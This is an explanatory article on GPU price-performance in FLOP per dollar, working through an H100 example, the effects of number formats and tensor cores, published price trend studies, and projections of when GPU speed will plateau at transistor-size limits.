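# GPU price-performance in FLOP per dollar, and how forecasts model gains from hardware specialisation

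## What FLOP per dollar measures and what a forecast of it needs

FLOP per dollar is the number of arithmetic operations a computer chip performs over its working life, divided by what the chip cost. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one addition or multiplication of two numbers stored in a binary version of scientific notation. Building modern AI systems takes an enormous amount of this arithmetic, so its price limits how much developers can do.

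A neural network consists largely of tables of numbers, called weights. Most of the arithmetic in training and running the network is matrix multiplication, which multiplies those tables by other tables. Few of the individual multiplications depend on one another, so a chip with thousands of small arithmetic units can do thousands of them at once. The graphics processing unit (GPU), which engineers first designed to draw images for video games, works this way. An accelerator is any chip built or adapted for AI arithmetic, including data-centre GPUs and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). The worked example below uses the H100, a data-centre GPU that NVIDIA announced in 2022.

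Forecasters want FLOP per dollar because the computation used in a training run equals the money spent on it times the computation each dollar buys. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from a research organisation that tracks the field, the computation used to train leading language models has grown 5-fold a year since 2020, while training costs have grown 3.5-fold a year. These rates imply that a dollar of training cost has bought roughly 1.4 times as much computation each year. Most of the growth in computation therefore came from higher spending, which cannot keep rising this fast for long. A training cost of 100 million dollars that grew 3.5-fold a year would pass 27 trillion dollars after ten years, close to the annual output of the United States. A forecast that extends beyond the time when budgets level off has to rely on better algorithms and on FLOP per dollar.

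Much of the published data measures FLOP/s per dollar, also called price-performance, rather than FLOP per dollar. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) defines price-performance as the calculations per second that a buyer gets for each inflation-adjusted dollar. FLOP per dollar counts all the calculations a chip performs over its life for each dollar, so it also depends on how long the chip runs. Writers often confuse the two. Epoch AI, in a survey of graphics-card prices, notes that Ajeya Cotra uses "FLOP per dollar" to mean total computation in her 2020 forecast of transformative AI, but then lists her trend in a table under FLOP/s per dollar. The levels of the two quantities differ by a factor of tens of millions. Confusing them mostly doesn't matter for growth rates, because both grow at the same pace as long as chips stay in use equally long and equally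 busy.

### The identity and a worked example

The relation between the two is an identity:

FLOP per dollar = (peak FLOP/s × utilisation × seconds of use) ÷ price

Peak FLOP/s is the highest rate the chip's design permits. Utilisation is the fraction of that rate a real workload achieves. The seconds of use run from purchase to retirement.

NVIDIA's specification table for the H100 SXM, the version for large servers, lists a peak of 1,979 teraFLOPS (trillion FLOP/s) in BF16, a 16-bit number format common in AI training. The figure has an asterisk because it assumes "sparsity", a feature that lets the chip skip multiplications by zero when the zeros fall in a fixed pattern. For dense matrices, which have no such pattern, the peak is half that, about 989 teraFLOPS. When NVIDIA (2022) announced the chip, it printed both speeds side by side, as preliminary values of 1,000 and 2,000. A forecaster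 who copies the larger number doubles the estimate of FLOP per dollar. Both numbers are calculated from the chip's design rather than measured. The dense figure is the product of the H100's 528 matrix units, the 1,024 operations each unit does per clock cycle, and about 1.83 billion cycles per second.

For the price, Epoch AI estimates that buyers paid about 30,000 dollars for an H100 in 2023. Take a utilisation of 35%, chosen for illustration, and three years of use, or 9.46e7 seconds (e7 means "times ten to the seventh power"). Then

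989e12 × 0.35 × 9.46e7 ÷ 30,000 ≈ 1.1e18 FLOP per dollar,

or about a billion billion operations for a dollar.

Two of these inputs are less certain than they look. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023), utilisation in AI training ranges from about 20% to 70%, depending on the size of the model and how its developers split the work among chips. Across that range, the result in the example varies from 6.2e17 to 2.2e18. A chip that reaches 35% utilisation during a run but sits idle for a fifth of its life averages 28%. The forecaster must subtract that idle time from either the utilisation or the seconds, but not both.

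One common reason for low utilisation is memory bandwidth, the number of bytes per second that can move between a chip's memory and its arithmetic units. The H100 can move 3.35 trillion bytes and perform 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or about 295 operations per byte. Each 16-bit number it fetches therefore has to take part in roughly 590 operations to keep the arithmetic units busy. Multiplying two large matrices easily meets that condition because it uses every number many times. Other steps fall far short of it, so faster arithmetic units don't speed them up.

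The seconds of use depend on a choice about amortisation, which means spreading a purchase price over the years of service. Epoch AI's 2023 survey used two years, as Cotra had, which would cut the example's result by a third, to about 7.3e17. In *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) set no fixed lifetime. They assumed that a chip loses about 28% of its value each year, in step with the improvement of newer chips, and charged a training run only for the value lost during the run. By this method, the hardware for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, cost 800 million dollars to buy, but the final training run cost only 40 million, including energy. At the same rate of depreciation, an H100 would keep about 38% of its price after three years, whereas the identity above gives it no remaining value by then.

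### Number formats and tensor cores

A number format sets how many bits store each number and how those bits are split between its size and its digits. FP32 uses 32 bits and holds about seven decimal places, according to Our World in Data. FP16 and BF16 use 16 bits, and FP8 uses 8. BF16 stores fewer digits than FP16 but covers a wider range of sizes. Using fewer bits reduces precision, but it also allows smaller circuits and means moving less data, and neural networks tolerate a good deal of rounding.

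The other factor is the tensor core, a unit inside a GPU that multiplies small matrices in a single instruction. The first version, which NVIDIA introduced with its V100 chip in 2017, multiplied 4-by-4 matrices in FP16 and added up the results in FP32, according to The Next Platform's *Deep Dive Into Nvidia’s “Hopper” GPU Architecture*. A general-purpose core multiplies the same numbers one pair at a time.

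Rerunning the example at full utilisation shows how much the result depends on these choices. Every row uses the same chip, price and three-year period.

| H100 arithmetic | Dense peak (trillion FLOP/s) | FLOP/s per dollar | FLOP per dollar over three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32, outside the tensor cores | 67 | 2.2e9 | 2.1e17 |
| TF32 (a 19-bit format), tensor cores | 495 | 1.6e10 | 1.6e18 |
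| BF16, tensor cores | 989 | 3.3e10 | 3.1e18 |
| FP8, tensor cores | 1,979 | 6.6e10 | 6.2e18 |

The H100's FLOP per dollar is almost 15 times higher in BF16 than in FP32, and most of that gain comes from its tensor cores, which are circuits built for matrices. NVIDIA's preliminary figures for 2022 separate their effect from that of the number format. Outside the tensor cores, the chip was expected to reach 60 trillion FLOP/s in FP32 and 120 trillion in FP16, so halving the bits doubled the speed. Moving the 16-bit work into the tensor cores raised it to 1,000 trillion, a further factor of about eight. People usually attribute the whole gain to the number format, which is fair as shorthand because different units handle the two formats on this chip. The distinction matters for a forecast because a chip that already has tensor cores cannot gain by adding them again.

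Whether a new chip counts as progress can depend on the number format. In a table of hardware speeds from Epoch AI, the B200, NVIDIA's successor to the H100, is slightly slower than the H100 in FP32 (62 trillion FLOP/s against 67) but more than twice as fast in 16-bit tensor arithmetic (2,200 against 990). Historical series still tend to use FP32 because it is the one format that old and new chips share, but FP32 rankings can leave out what makes a chip useful for AI. In Epoch AI's 2023 survey, the best FP32 value was a gaming card, AMD's Radeon RX 7900 XTX, at 4.2e18 FLOP per dollar over two years. An H100 at 30,000 dollars provides about 1.4e17 on the same basis, a thirtieth as much. AI companies bought H100s anyway, for their tensor cores and for the fast links between chips, which gaming cards lack and the identity omits.

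### What the purchase price leaves out

The 30,000-dollar price of an H100 covers only the module, which has to be installed in a server, networked and powered before it can be used. Cottier and colleagues estimated from NVIDIA's prices that a chip's share of a finished server costs about 1.64 times as much as the bare chip, and that networking the servers into a cluster multiplies the cost by another 1.23. Together the two factors double the price of an H100 to about 60,000 dollars and halve the example's price-performance to 5.4e17 FLOP per dollar. The server factor is based on only three chips, though their ratios are close, between 1.54 and 1.69.

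On average, chips made up 44% of the hardware and energy cost of the leading models that Cottier and colleagues studied. The rest of the server made up 29%, the links between servers 17% and energy 9%. These figures exclude the cost of data-centre buildings, maintenance and site staff.

Because these shares change, in a direction that depends on where an improvement comes from, a forecaster who ignores them can get the growth rate wrong. If the price of chips halves and nothing else changes, the total bill falls by 22%, and computation per dollar of total cost rises by only 28%. If a chip instead runs twice as fast at the same price, in the same server and on the same power, computation per dollar of total cost doubles. Computation per dollar spent on the chip alone doubles in both cases.

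### Doubling times and orders of magnitude

Studies report growth in three interchangeable ways. A growth factor gives the multiple per year. A doubling time is how long a steadily growing quantity takes to double. An order of magnitude (OOM) is a factor of ten, and OOMs per year are the base-10 logarithm of the yearly growth factor, so that

doubling time in years = 0.301 ÷ OOMs per year.

Growth of 26% a year is 0.1 OOM a year, or a doubling every three years. According to Epoch AI's dashboard, the performance per dollar of AI chips has grown 49% a year since 2023, which is 0.17 OOM a year, or a doubling every 1.7 years.

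The logarithmic form is useful because it turns gains that multiply into gains that add. Training computation, for example, grows by 0.70 OOM a year, of which 0.54 comes from rising cost and 0.16 from more computation per dollar. Doubling times make large differences in growth look small. Over a decade, a doubling time of 2.5 years yields a 16-fold gain, while one of 1.7 years yields a 59-fold gain.

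### Where improvements come from, and how to count them once

Five sources of improvement feed the identity, and each acts on a particular term:

- Smaller transistors let a manufacturer fit more circuits into the same area and run them faster or on less power, which raises peak FLOP/s.
- More cores, or a larger chip to hold them, also raise the peak, though a larger chip costs more to make.
- Specialisation fits the chip to the workload. Tensor cores and short number formats raise the peak; better use of memory raises utilisation.
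- A lower price, whether from cheaper manufacturing or a thinner profit margin, shrinks the denominator. It needs no change in the chip.
- Longer use adds seconds.

The H100 has roughly 6 times the peak speed of the A100, NVIDIA's 2020 chip. NVIDIA attributes the increase to 22% more processor blocks, new tensor cores that double the speed of each block, another doubling from FP8, and clocks about 1.3 times as fast. Multiplying these factors gives 1.22 × 2 × 2 × 1.3, or about 6.3.

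Of the two doublings, only the one from FP8 was a new gain from specialisation in that generation, measured against general-purpose arithmetic. According to the same announcement, the general-purpose FP32 units in each block also doubled in speed, clock for clock. In 16-bit arithmetic, the A100's tensor cores ran 16 times as fast as its FP32 units, and on the H100 the ratio is about 15. The other doubling probably owes much to smaller transistors, which left room for more circuits of both kinds. NVIDIA also credits the new manufacturing process with making the extra blocks and higher clocks possible. A forecaster who multiplied the four factors together and then by a fifth for smaller transistors would count the new process twice.

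The same error also occurs in less obvious places. The A100 had no FP8, so a trend line drawn through each chip's fastest tensor speed already includes the jump to 8 bits. Multiplying that trend by two for "the move to FP8" turns a 6-fold gain into a 13-fold one. A trend in FP32 avoids this, so a forecaster can add a separate allowance for specialisation. Cottier and colleagues' figure of 0.14 OOM a year comes from 32-bit price-performance and explicitly excludes the one-time gains from tensor cores and shorter formats. Any trend in FLOP/s per dollar also includes past price cuts, so adding them separately would count them twice. Similarly, a specialisation gain estimated from measured running times instead of data sheets already includes any rise in utilisation from better use of memory. How long chips stay in use also depends on the other factors, because the faster new chips improve, the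 sooner it pays to replace old ones.

Forecasts usually hold utilisation and lifetime fixed and project the speed of leading chips, their price, and an extra multiple for specialisation. Modellers cap the extra multiple because its sources run out. For example, a number format can shrink from 32 bits to 16, 8 and then 4, but there is little left to remove after that. The cap is 250-fold in Epoch AI's Direct Approach, a 2023 model of when transformative AI might arrive.

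## Two records of list prices: 470 graphics cards to 2021, and Nvidia's data-centre GPUs to 2025

Forecasts of FLOP per dollar usually start from a record of launch prices. In 2022 Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI collected prices and speeds for 470 graphics cards and concluded that FLOP/s per dollar had doubled about every 2.5 years. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) covers only the GPUs that NVIDIA sells for data centres, and finds that their price-performance in 16-bit arithmetic grew by 40.8% a year, doubling every 2.0 years. Over a decade, the first rate gives a 16-fold gain and the second a 31-fold gain. The records cover different chips and kinds of arithmetic, so the higher rate doesn't show that progress has sped up.

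### The 470 graphics cards

Hobbhahn and Besiroglu merged two older collections. The Median Group, a research organisation, had compiled 223 NVIDIA and AMD cards in 2018, and a 2019 paper by Sun and colleagues supplied 413 cards from NVIDIA, AMD and Intel. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu cut these 636 entries to 470 by removing cards that appeared in both lists, near-identical versions of one product (such as NVIDIA's Tesla K40c and K40d), and all cards from before 2006. They excluded the pre-2006 cards because they could not check the speeds against data sheets and because those cards predate general-purpose computing on GPUs. For 20 cards, the listed 16-bit speed was about 60 times lower than the 32-bit speed, so they suspected an error and discarded the 16-bit figures. They published their code but not the data.

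Speed here means peak FP32 performance, except in one check that uses FP16. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu fitted an exponential trend to FLOP/s per dollar for the whole set and for several subsets. The growth rates in the last column are calculated from their doubling times.

| Sample | Cards | Doubling time in years (95% interval) | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cards, FP32 | 470 | 2.46 (2.24 to 2.72) | 33% |
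| Cards used in machine learning, FP32 | 26 | 2.07 (1.54 to 3.13) | 40% |
| Top cards, FP32 | 57 | 2.95 (2.54 to 3.52) | 26% |
| Cards with a known FP16 speed, FP16 | 91 | 2.30 (1.69 to 3.62) | 35% |

For the "top" cards, Hobbhahn and Besiroglu picked the card with the most FLOP/s per dollar in each month, rather than the fastest. The price-performance of these cards improved more slowly than that of cards in general, so ordinary cards were catching up with them.

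Hobbhahn and Besiroglu preferred the slower rate for all cards to the rate for machine-learning cards, although the latter seems more relevant to a forecast about AI. To identify the machine-learning cards, they listed 42 GPU models that researchers had used in 75 papers on milestone AI systems, and found 26 of them in their data. With so few cards, the interval runs from a 9-fold to a 90-fold gain in a decade, and the rate for all cards falls well inside it. They also suspected that the faster trend partly reflects which cards researchers chose to buy. The older cards in the subset were middling value for their time, whereas the newest were among the best buys. A laboratory that switches from middling cards to the best ones gets more for its money even if no card on the market improves, but it can make that switch only once.

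Hobbhahn and Besiroglu therefore called a two-year doubling time too aggressive. They considered anything below two years or above three implausible and settled on about 2.5 years, the value Cotra had assumed in 2020. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) nevertheless put the doubling time for AI accelerators between 2006 and 2021 at about two years in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*.

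The prices of these cards rose by only about 2% a year. Peak speed across the 470 cards doubled every 2.31 years, which is 0.130 OOM a year, while speed per dollar grew by 0.122 OOM a year. Both trends are fitted to the same cards, so the difference of 0.008 OOM a year is the growth in price. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu do not say whether they adjusted for inflation. US consumer prices also rose by about 2% a year in that period, so adjusting for inflation could shift the trend in speed per dollar by roughly that much.

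### Why earlier estimates ran from 1.5 to 4.4 years

The Median Group itself estimated that FLOP per dollar doubled every 1.5 years. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu found problems in the group's estimates, which the group later corrected. The unverifiable cards from before 2006 also came from the group's collection. Either may have contributed to the fast rate.

Hobbhahn and Besiroglu attribute the estimate at the slow end, a doubling time of 4.4 years in FP32, to Bergal (2019). They list two other doubling times from the same analysis, 3.0 years in FP16 and 1.8 years for FP16 "fused multiply-add", an instruction that multiplies two numbers and adds a third with a single rounding. The choice of arithmetic alone therefore changed the doubling time by a factor of more than two. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu distrusted the 1.8-year figure because Bergal had fitted only the successive record-holders, which left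 nine data points.

The 4.4-year figure is uncertain. Bergal's analysis appeared on the website of AI Impacts, a research project on AI forecasting. AI Impacts' *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS* (2020) gives headline figures of a tenfold fall in price over roughly 17 years in FP32, 10 years in FP16 and 5 years in fused multiply-add. These correspond to doubling times of 5.1, 3.0 and 1.5 years, so they match Hobbhahn and Besiroglu's list only for plain FP16. AI Impacts had earlier used launch prices on Wikipedia to estimate a tenfold gain every 10 to 16 years in FP32, or a doubling every 3.0 to 4.8 years.

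A change in the pace of progress cannot explain much of this spread, because Bergal's data went back 13 years and so covered nearly the same period as the 470 cards. The remaining explanations are the selection of cards, the prices and the fitting method. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu had more cards than any earlier GPU estimate and used all of them rather than only the record-holders, which is a good reason to prefer their result for FP32.

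### NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs, 2007 to 2025

Del Sozzo and colleagues, a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), took the opposite approach and narrowed the sample. Their 102 GPUs run from NVIDIA's Tesla C870 of 2007 to its Blackwell Ultra B300 of 2025. NVIDIA has over 90% of the data-centre market, and leaving out gaming cards removes differences that have to do with graphics. For each quantity Y, they fitted the curve

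Y = α × e^(βt),

where t is the year. Annual growth is then e^β − 1, and the doubling time is 0.693 ÷ β.

Del Sozzo and colleagues measure speed on a chip's general-purpose cores until its tensor cores support the format, then switch to the tensor cores. The switch happens in 2017 for FP16 and in 2020 for FP32, though for FP32 the tensor cores work in TF32, a 19-bit format. NVIDIA's data-centre chips had no FP16 hardware before 2016, so the FP16 series repeats the FP32 speed for earlier years. All speeds in the following table are dense peaks, and prices are in release-year dollars.

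| Growth a year | All data-centre GPUs | Fastest GPU of each year |
|---|---|---|
| FP16 speed | 62.3% | 68.7% |
| FP32 speed | 51.4% | 57.8% |
| Memory size | 23.4% | 29.8% |
| Memory bandwidth | 22.6% | 29.6% |
| Release price | 14.8% | 22.7% |
| FP16 speed per dollar | 40.8% | about 37.5% |
| FP32 speed per dollar | 31.3% | about 28.6% |
| Memory size per dollar | 9.0% | 5.8% |
| Memory bandwidth per dollar | 7.8% | 5.6% |

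The growth factor of price-performance should equal the growth factor of speed divided by the growth factor of price. For all GPUs, 1.623 ÷ 1.148 is about 1.41, or 41% a year, close to the 40.8% that Del Sozzo and colleagues fitted directly. The figures differ slightly because they used all 102 GPUs for speed but had prices for only 68. All the yearly top chips have prices, so the division is exact for them. For memory size, 1.298 ÷ 1.227 = 1.058, which matches the 5.8% in the table. The two values marked "about" come from the same division.

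For the right-hand column, Del Sozzo and colleagues chose the GPU with the highest average peak speed across FP16, FP32 and 64-bit arithmetic in each year, provided they could find a price. These 18 chips gained speed faster than the rest, but their prices, which ranged from 1,300 to 55,000 dollars, doubled every 3.4 years. The faster rise in price outweighed the extra speed, so performance per dollar improved a little more slowly for these chips than for data-centre GPUs in general. A forecast based on the leading chips' speed therefore has to use their prices as well. Combining their 68.7% annual growth in speed with the 14.8% annual growth in price for data-centre GPUs in general would give a 47% annual gain in performance per dollar, which neither group achieved.

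Memory per dollar grew much more slowly than arithmetic speed per dollar. Memory size per dollar grew 9.0% a year and bandwidth per dollar 7.8%, which amount to factors of about 2.4 and 2.1 over a decade, compared with 31 for FP16 speed. NVIDIA's move in 2016 to high-bandwidth memory, which stacks memory chips beside the processor, sped up the growth of both size and bandwidth. But GPUs with this memory also cost more, which cancelled most of the benefit per dollar.

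### How tensor cores steepen the trend

In Epoch AI's 2023 survey, Hobbhahn, Lennart Heim and Gökçe Aydos again measured FP32 per dollar, this time using inflation-adjusted prices and accelerators that researchers had used in notable AI work. The doubling time was 2.1 years for 33 such chips (90% interval 1.6 to 2.9) and 2.5 years for general GPUs. The 2022 pattern held up with newer chips, but the AI sample was still too small to tell the two rates apart.

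FP32 figures leave out the higher speeds that accelerators reach in other number formats. In the 2023 survey, accelerators ran FP16 on their tensor cores about 8 times as fast as ordinary FP32 on average, TF32 about 5 times as fast, and 8-bit integers about 13 times as fast.

A single jump of that size has a surprisingly large effect on a fitted trend. Suppose that NVIDIA had released its chips evenly over 18 years and that every chip from the tenth year onwards gained a factor of 8. The slope that the jump adds to the line is

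6 × c × (1 − c) × h ÷ T,

where h is the jump in OOMs (0.90), T the length of the record (18 years) and c the point at which the jump occurs, as a fraction of the record (10/18). The result is 0.074 OOM a year, or about 19% a year. Growth of 40.8% is 0.149 OOM a year, so the move to 16-bit tensor cores could account for roughly half of the trend in FP16 per dollar.

The calculation is crude, because NVIDIA did not release chips evenly and the factor varies from chip to chip, but it fits the other evidence. Taking the 19% out of the growth in FP16 speed (1.623 ÷ 1.187) leaves about 37% a year. Speed across the 470 graphics cards grew by 35% a year. Epoch AI's *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* puts growth in 16-bit speed at 36% a year, before the additional gains from tensor cores and optimised formats. Measured on general-purpose cores,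 data-centre GPUs seem to have gained speed at about the same pace as other hardware.

Individual chips show the same pattern. Among the yearly top chips, FP16 price-performance ranges from 2.3e8 to 5e10 FLOP/s per dollar, a more than 200-fold difference. The H100 delivers 2.2e9 FLOP/s per dollar on its general-purpose FP32 cores, only about ten times the lowest FP16 value.

Del Sozzo and colleagues defend combining the two kinds of core in one series. They argue that the cores compete for space on the chip, so giving up some general-purpose circuits makes room for more tensor cores. NVIDIA did this with the B300, which has few 64-bit units. A series that tracked only general-purpose cores could show a decline in a year when buyers got a much better chip for AI.

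This is a sound argument for describing what buyers received, but a weaker one for extending the line into the future. Del Sozzo and colleagues criticise Huang's law, NVIDIA's rule of thumb for the growth of AI speed, for mixing number formats as though bits could keep shrinking. They say their own series avoids this flaw because chips before 2016 did handle 16-bit work at 32-bit speed. That is true of the data, but the trend still includes a change of format that NVIDIA could make only once. They also doubt that their rates will continue, because shorter formats and chips assembled from several pieces of silicon may soon bring diminishing returns. The 40.8% already includes much of what a separate allowance for specialisation would add, and the 49.7% they report when they also count sparsity includes even more.

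### Rising prices and an accidental agreement

Despite the large gains from tensor cores, FLOP/s per dollar grew only somewhat faster for data-centre GPUs (40.8% a year) than for the 470 graphics cards (33%), because data-centre prices rose faster. They increased by 14.8% a year, compared with about 2% for the graphics cards. Had the graphics cards' prices followed the data-centre trend, their FLOP/s per dollar would have grown by only about 18% a year (1.35 ÷ 1.148). The extra speed from tensor cores somewhat outweighed the faster rise in prices.

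In FP32 the two effects nearly cancel. Del Sozzo and colleagues compare their rates with those in Epoch AI's later work:

| Growth a year | Del Sozzo and colleagues | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| FP16 speed | 62% | 36% |
| FP16 speed per dollar | 41% | 30% |
| FP32 speed | 51% | 28% |
| FP32 speed per dollar | 31% | 30% |

The agreement in the bottom row on a rate of about 30% is largely an accident, as the row above it shows. Speed grew almost twice as fast in the MIT series, which includes tensor cores from 2020, but higher prices offset the difference. Del Sozzo and colleagues also discuss a study by the economist Martin Baily and colleagues, who found that the price of a unit of FP32 speed fell by about 24% a year across NVIDIA and AMD cards of all classes, which means 32% more speed per dollar. Four estimates in FP32 therefore lie between 30% and 33% a year, even though they describe different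 markets and, in the MIT case, a different kind of circuit.

The agreement could easily end. NVIDIA added TF32 tensor cores in 2020 and cannot repeat that step, but its prices could keep rising. If prices kept growing by 14.8% a year while speed grew at the 35 to 37% a year typical of general-purpose cores, price-performance would improve by only 18 or 19% a year and take about four years to double. If NVIDIA's profit margins fell, price-performance could instead grow faster than speed for a while.

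### Inflation and missing list prices

Inflation cannot explain why the MIT rate is higher. When the general price level has risen, adjusting for inflation makes older chips more expensive in today's money, which raises the growth in FLOP/s per dollar. For example, the 49% a year that Epoch AI reports for chips sold since 2023 would be 45% without the adjustment. Del Sozzo and colleagues used unadjusted prices, so adjusting them for consumer price inflation would widen the gap between their 41% and Epoch AI's 30%.

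Missing prices are harder to deal with, because NVIDIA normally announces no retail price for its most advanced data-centre chips and large buyers negotiate their own terms. Del Sozzo and colleagues had to leave a third of their GPUs out of the per-dollar trends, and they estimated the B300's price from that of a larger system containing several B300s.

Among the 68 GPUs with a price, FP16 per dollar grew by 40.8% a year and price by 14.8%, which together imply that speed grew by 61.6% a year (1.408 × 1.148). Speed grew by 62.3% a year among all 102 GPUs, so leaving out those without a price barely changes the growth in speed. We can't tell from these figures whether the missing prices were unusual, and the known prices vary widely. The year of release explains 97% of the variation in price among each year's top chips but only 54% among all the GPUs with a price.

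Hobbhahn and Besiroglu ran a similar check in 2022. They had speeds for 1,848 GPUs, about four times as many as they had prices for, and the trend in speed was almost the same in the larger set. But the cards with known prices tended to be faster, perhaps because popular, powerful cards attract more price reports.

Epoch AI takes missing launch prices for its hardware database, which now covers more than 180 accelerators, from news coverage and price archives. Del Sozzo and colleagues drew on that database for some of their prices, so the two groups' figures are not fully independent. For chips that customers could only rent, such as Google's TPUs, the 2023 survey estimated prices from Google Cloud's rental rates in July 2023, assuming a 40% profit margin. A 2023 rental rate may well understate what an older chip cost when it was new, which would make the old chip look like better value and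 flatten the trend.

Epoch AI later changed its method for leading data-centre chips. *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30% Each Year* (Rahman, 2024) reports the rate in its title, equivalent to a doubling about every 2.6 years. Epoch AI priced each GPU at one-eighth of the full cost of a DGX, NVIDIA's eight-GPU server, at the time of the GPU's release. It then used a producer price index for the data industry to convert these figures to prices in October 2022, when the H100 came out. Server prices are easier to look up than single-module prices, and they include the links between chips that AI training needs. Using them lowers FLOP/s per dollar by roughly 40%, if the markup of 1.64 that Cottier and colleagues estimated is typical. The growth rate should change little as long as that markup stays constant.

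## Projecting the fastest GPUs to the limits of transistor size

The two price records show a rate of growth but not when it will end. Transistors, the switches in a chip's circuits, cannot shrink below the size of a few atoms, so a trend that relies on shrinking them has to slow eventually. In *Predicting GPU Performance* (Epoch AI, 2022), Hobbhahn and Besiroglu projected that the fastest GPUs would stop improving between 2027 and 2035, at a peak of 1e14 to 1e15 FLOP/s in FP32, not counting tensor cores. Epoch AI later used this projection as the baseline for its Direct Approach forecast. AMD's MI300X passed the lower end of the projected performance range at the end of 2023, and several other chips have done so since.

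### Speed from cores and process size

One part of the model relates a GPU's speed to its features, and the other projects those features into the future. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu fitted both to data on 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. They started with 21 features that might drive speed and dropped those that correlated weakly with it, changed erratically over time or had no causal link to it. The six that remained were the number of cores (here, general-purpose arithmetic units), process size, clock speed and three measures of memory. Process size is the figure in nanometres (nm, billionths of a metre) that manufacturers use to name a generation of transistors, such as "7 nm".

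The number of cores alone explained 93.6% of the variation in speed, with both on a logarithmic scale. Adding process size raised this to 95.0%, and all six features together reached 96.8%. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu kept only cores and process size because that pair scored best on the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises a model for every extra variable. The fitted equation is

log10(FLOP/s) = 10.0674 + 0.9186 × log10(cores) − 0.3970 × log10(process size in nm).

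Doubling the number of cores at a fixed process size raises the predicted speed by 89%, while halving the process size with the same number of cores raises it by 32%. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu warn that these estimates may not show the separate effects of cores and process size, because the two have changed together over the years.

NVIDIA's A100 has 6,912 cores and a 7 nm process, which gives

10.0674 + 0.9186 × 3.8396 − 0.3970 × 0.8451 = 13.259,

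or 1.8e13 FLOP/s. The data sheet lists 1.95e13, so the prediction is 7% too low. But the A100 dates from 2020, inside the period of the fit. The RTX 5090, NVIDIA's top gaming card of 2025, is a harder test. NVIDIA's *GeForce RTX 5090* page lists 21,760 cores, and TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090 Founders Edition*, a review on a hardware site, identifies the process as a variant of 5 nm. From these figures the equation gives 5.9e13 FLOP/s. TechPowerUp lists 1.05e14, which is 76% higher.

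The whole error comes from the clock speed. An NVIDIA core can do one multiplication and one addition per clock cycle, so a card's peak FP32 speed is twice the number of cores times the clock speed. The predicted 5.9e13 FLOP/s corresponds to a clock speed of 1.37 billion cycles per second, whereas the RTX 5090 runs at up to 2.41 billion. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu left clock speed out partly because they thought it had barely risen for years and partly because their data lacked it for about half of the GPUs.

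The paper's results suggest that the missing values affected the choice of variables. Adding clock speed to cores and process size lowered the explained variation from 95.0% to 94.7%. An extra variable can't lower the explained variation in an ordinary regression on the same GPUs, so the two fits must have used different sets of GPUs. Scores on the Bayesian criterion aren't comparable between different sets either, so they give no good reason to ignore clock speed.

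### Two limits and two kinks

In the data, the typical GPU's core count doubled every 2.70 years and its process size halved every 4.76 years. Combining these trends in the equation gives growth of 0.127 orders of magnitude a year, or a doubling every 2.4 years. Cores account for about four-fifths of that growth. To project the fastest GPUs, Hobbhahn and Besiroglu fitted trends to the edges of the data rather than the middle. They used the smallest 5% for process size and a random choice among the 80th, 85th, 90th and 95th percentiles for core count. The resulting speed doubles every 2.69 years.

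Each feature follows its trend until it reaches a limit:

process size = the larger of its trend value and the smallest workable size

cores = the smaller of their trend value and (transistors on the chip ÷ fewest transistors per core)

Hobbhahn and Besiroglu's general formula takes the larger value in both cases. This is presumably a mistake, since an upper limit on the number of cores requires the smaller value.

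The smallest workable size is uncertain because a transistor can fail in several ways. A voltage on its gate switches the current through a channel on or off. If the channel is too short or the insulation too thin, electrons leak through even when the switch is off. Published limits range from about 3 nm for the length of the gate to 0.7 nm for the width of the "fin", the thin ridge that forms the channel in modern transistors. Researchers built a prototype with a fin about that wide in 2020. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu drew the limit at random from a distribution with a median of 1.5 nm and 97% of its weight below 3 nm.

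Once transistors stop shrinking, a chip of a given size can hold only a fixed number of them, so designers can add cores only by making each core simpler, with fewer transistors. The lowest figure for any GPU in the data was 600,000 transistors per core. Among GPUs that researchers had used for large machine-learning experiments, the lowest was about 2.5 million. The model's distribution for the minimum number of transistors per core has a median of 1.35 million.

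Each of the 1,000 simulated trajectories therefore bends twice. It bends first when process size reaches its limit and only the number of cores keeps growing, at a median date of 2030. It bends again and becomes flat when cores cannot become any simpler, at a median date of 2033. At a process size of 1.5 nm, the equation gives 1e14 FLOP/s for about 23,000 cores, which is nearly what the RTX 5090 already has, and 1e15 FLOP/s for about 280,000.

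A second projection, for the median GPU, casts doubt on the height of the plateau. It has kinks in 2034 and 2039 and a final speed of 3e14 to 5e15 FLOP/s, so the median GPU would end up faster than the fastest GPUs, even though both should face the same physical limits. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu call this result counterintuitive, attribute it to the steeper trend for median GPUs, and trust the projection for the fastest GPUs more. If their explanation is right, the plateau depends on the slope of the historical trend as well as on physics.

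### The figure of 1e22 to 1e23 FLOP per dollar

Hobbhahn and Besiroglu also state that GPUs at the limits of transistor size would provide 1e22 to 1e23 FLOP per dollar, assuming constant prices and three years of use. In three years, a GPU running at 1e14 FLOP/s performs 9.5e21 operations, and one running at 1e15 FLOP/s performs 9.5e22. These totals nearly match the ends of the stated range, so the figure seems to be the lifetime output of one GPU, not divided by its price.

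At 30,000 dollars, the price of an H100 in the earlier example, the range would be 3e17 to 3e18 FLOP per dollar. For a 2,000-dollar gaming card, it would be 5e18 to 5e19. A forecaster who uses the printed figure overstates FLOP per dollar by a factor equal to the GPU's price in dollars. The plateau is only 1.5 to 15 times the H100's FP32 speed of 6.7e13 FLOP/s, so at constant prices, FP32 performance per dollar can rise only by the same factor.

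Hobbhahn and Besiroglu note that owners would probably keep their GPUs for longer than three years once new ones stopped improving. Using them for ten years would multiply the result by 3.3.

### Process names and foundry roadmaps

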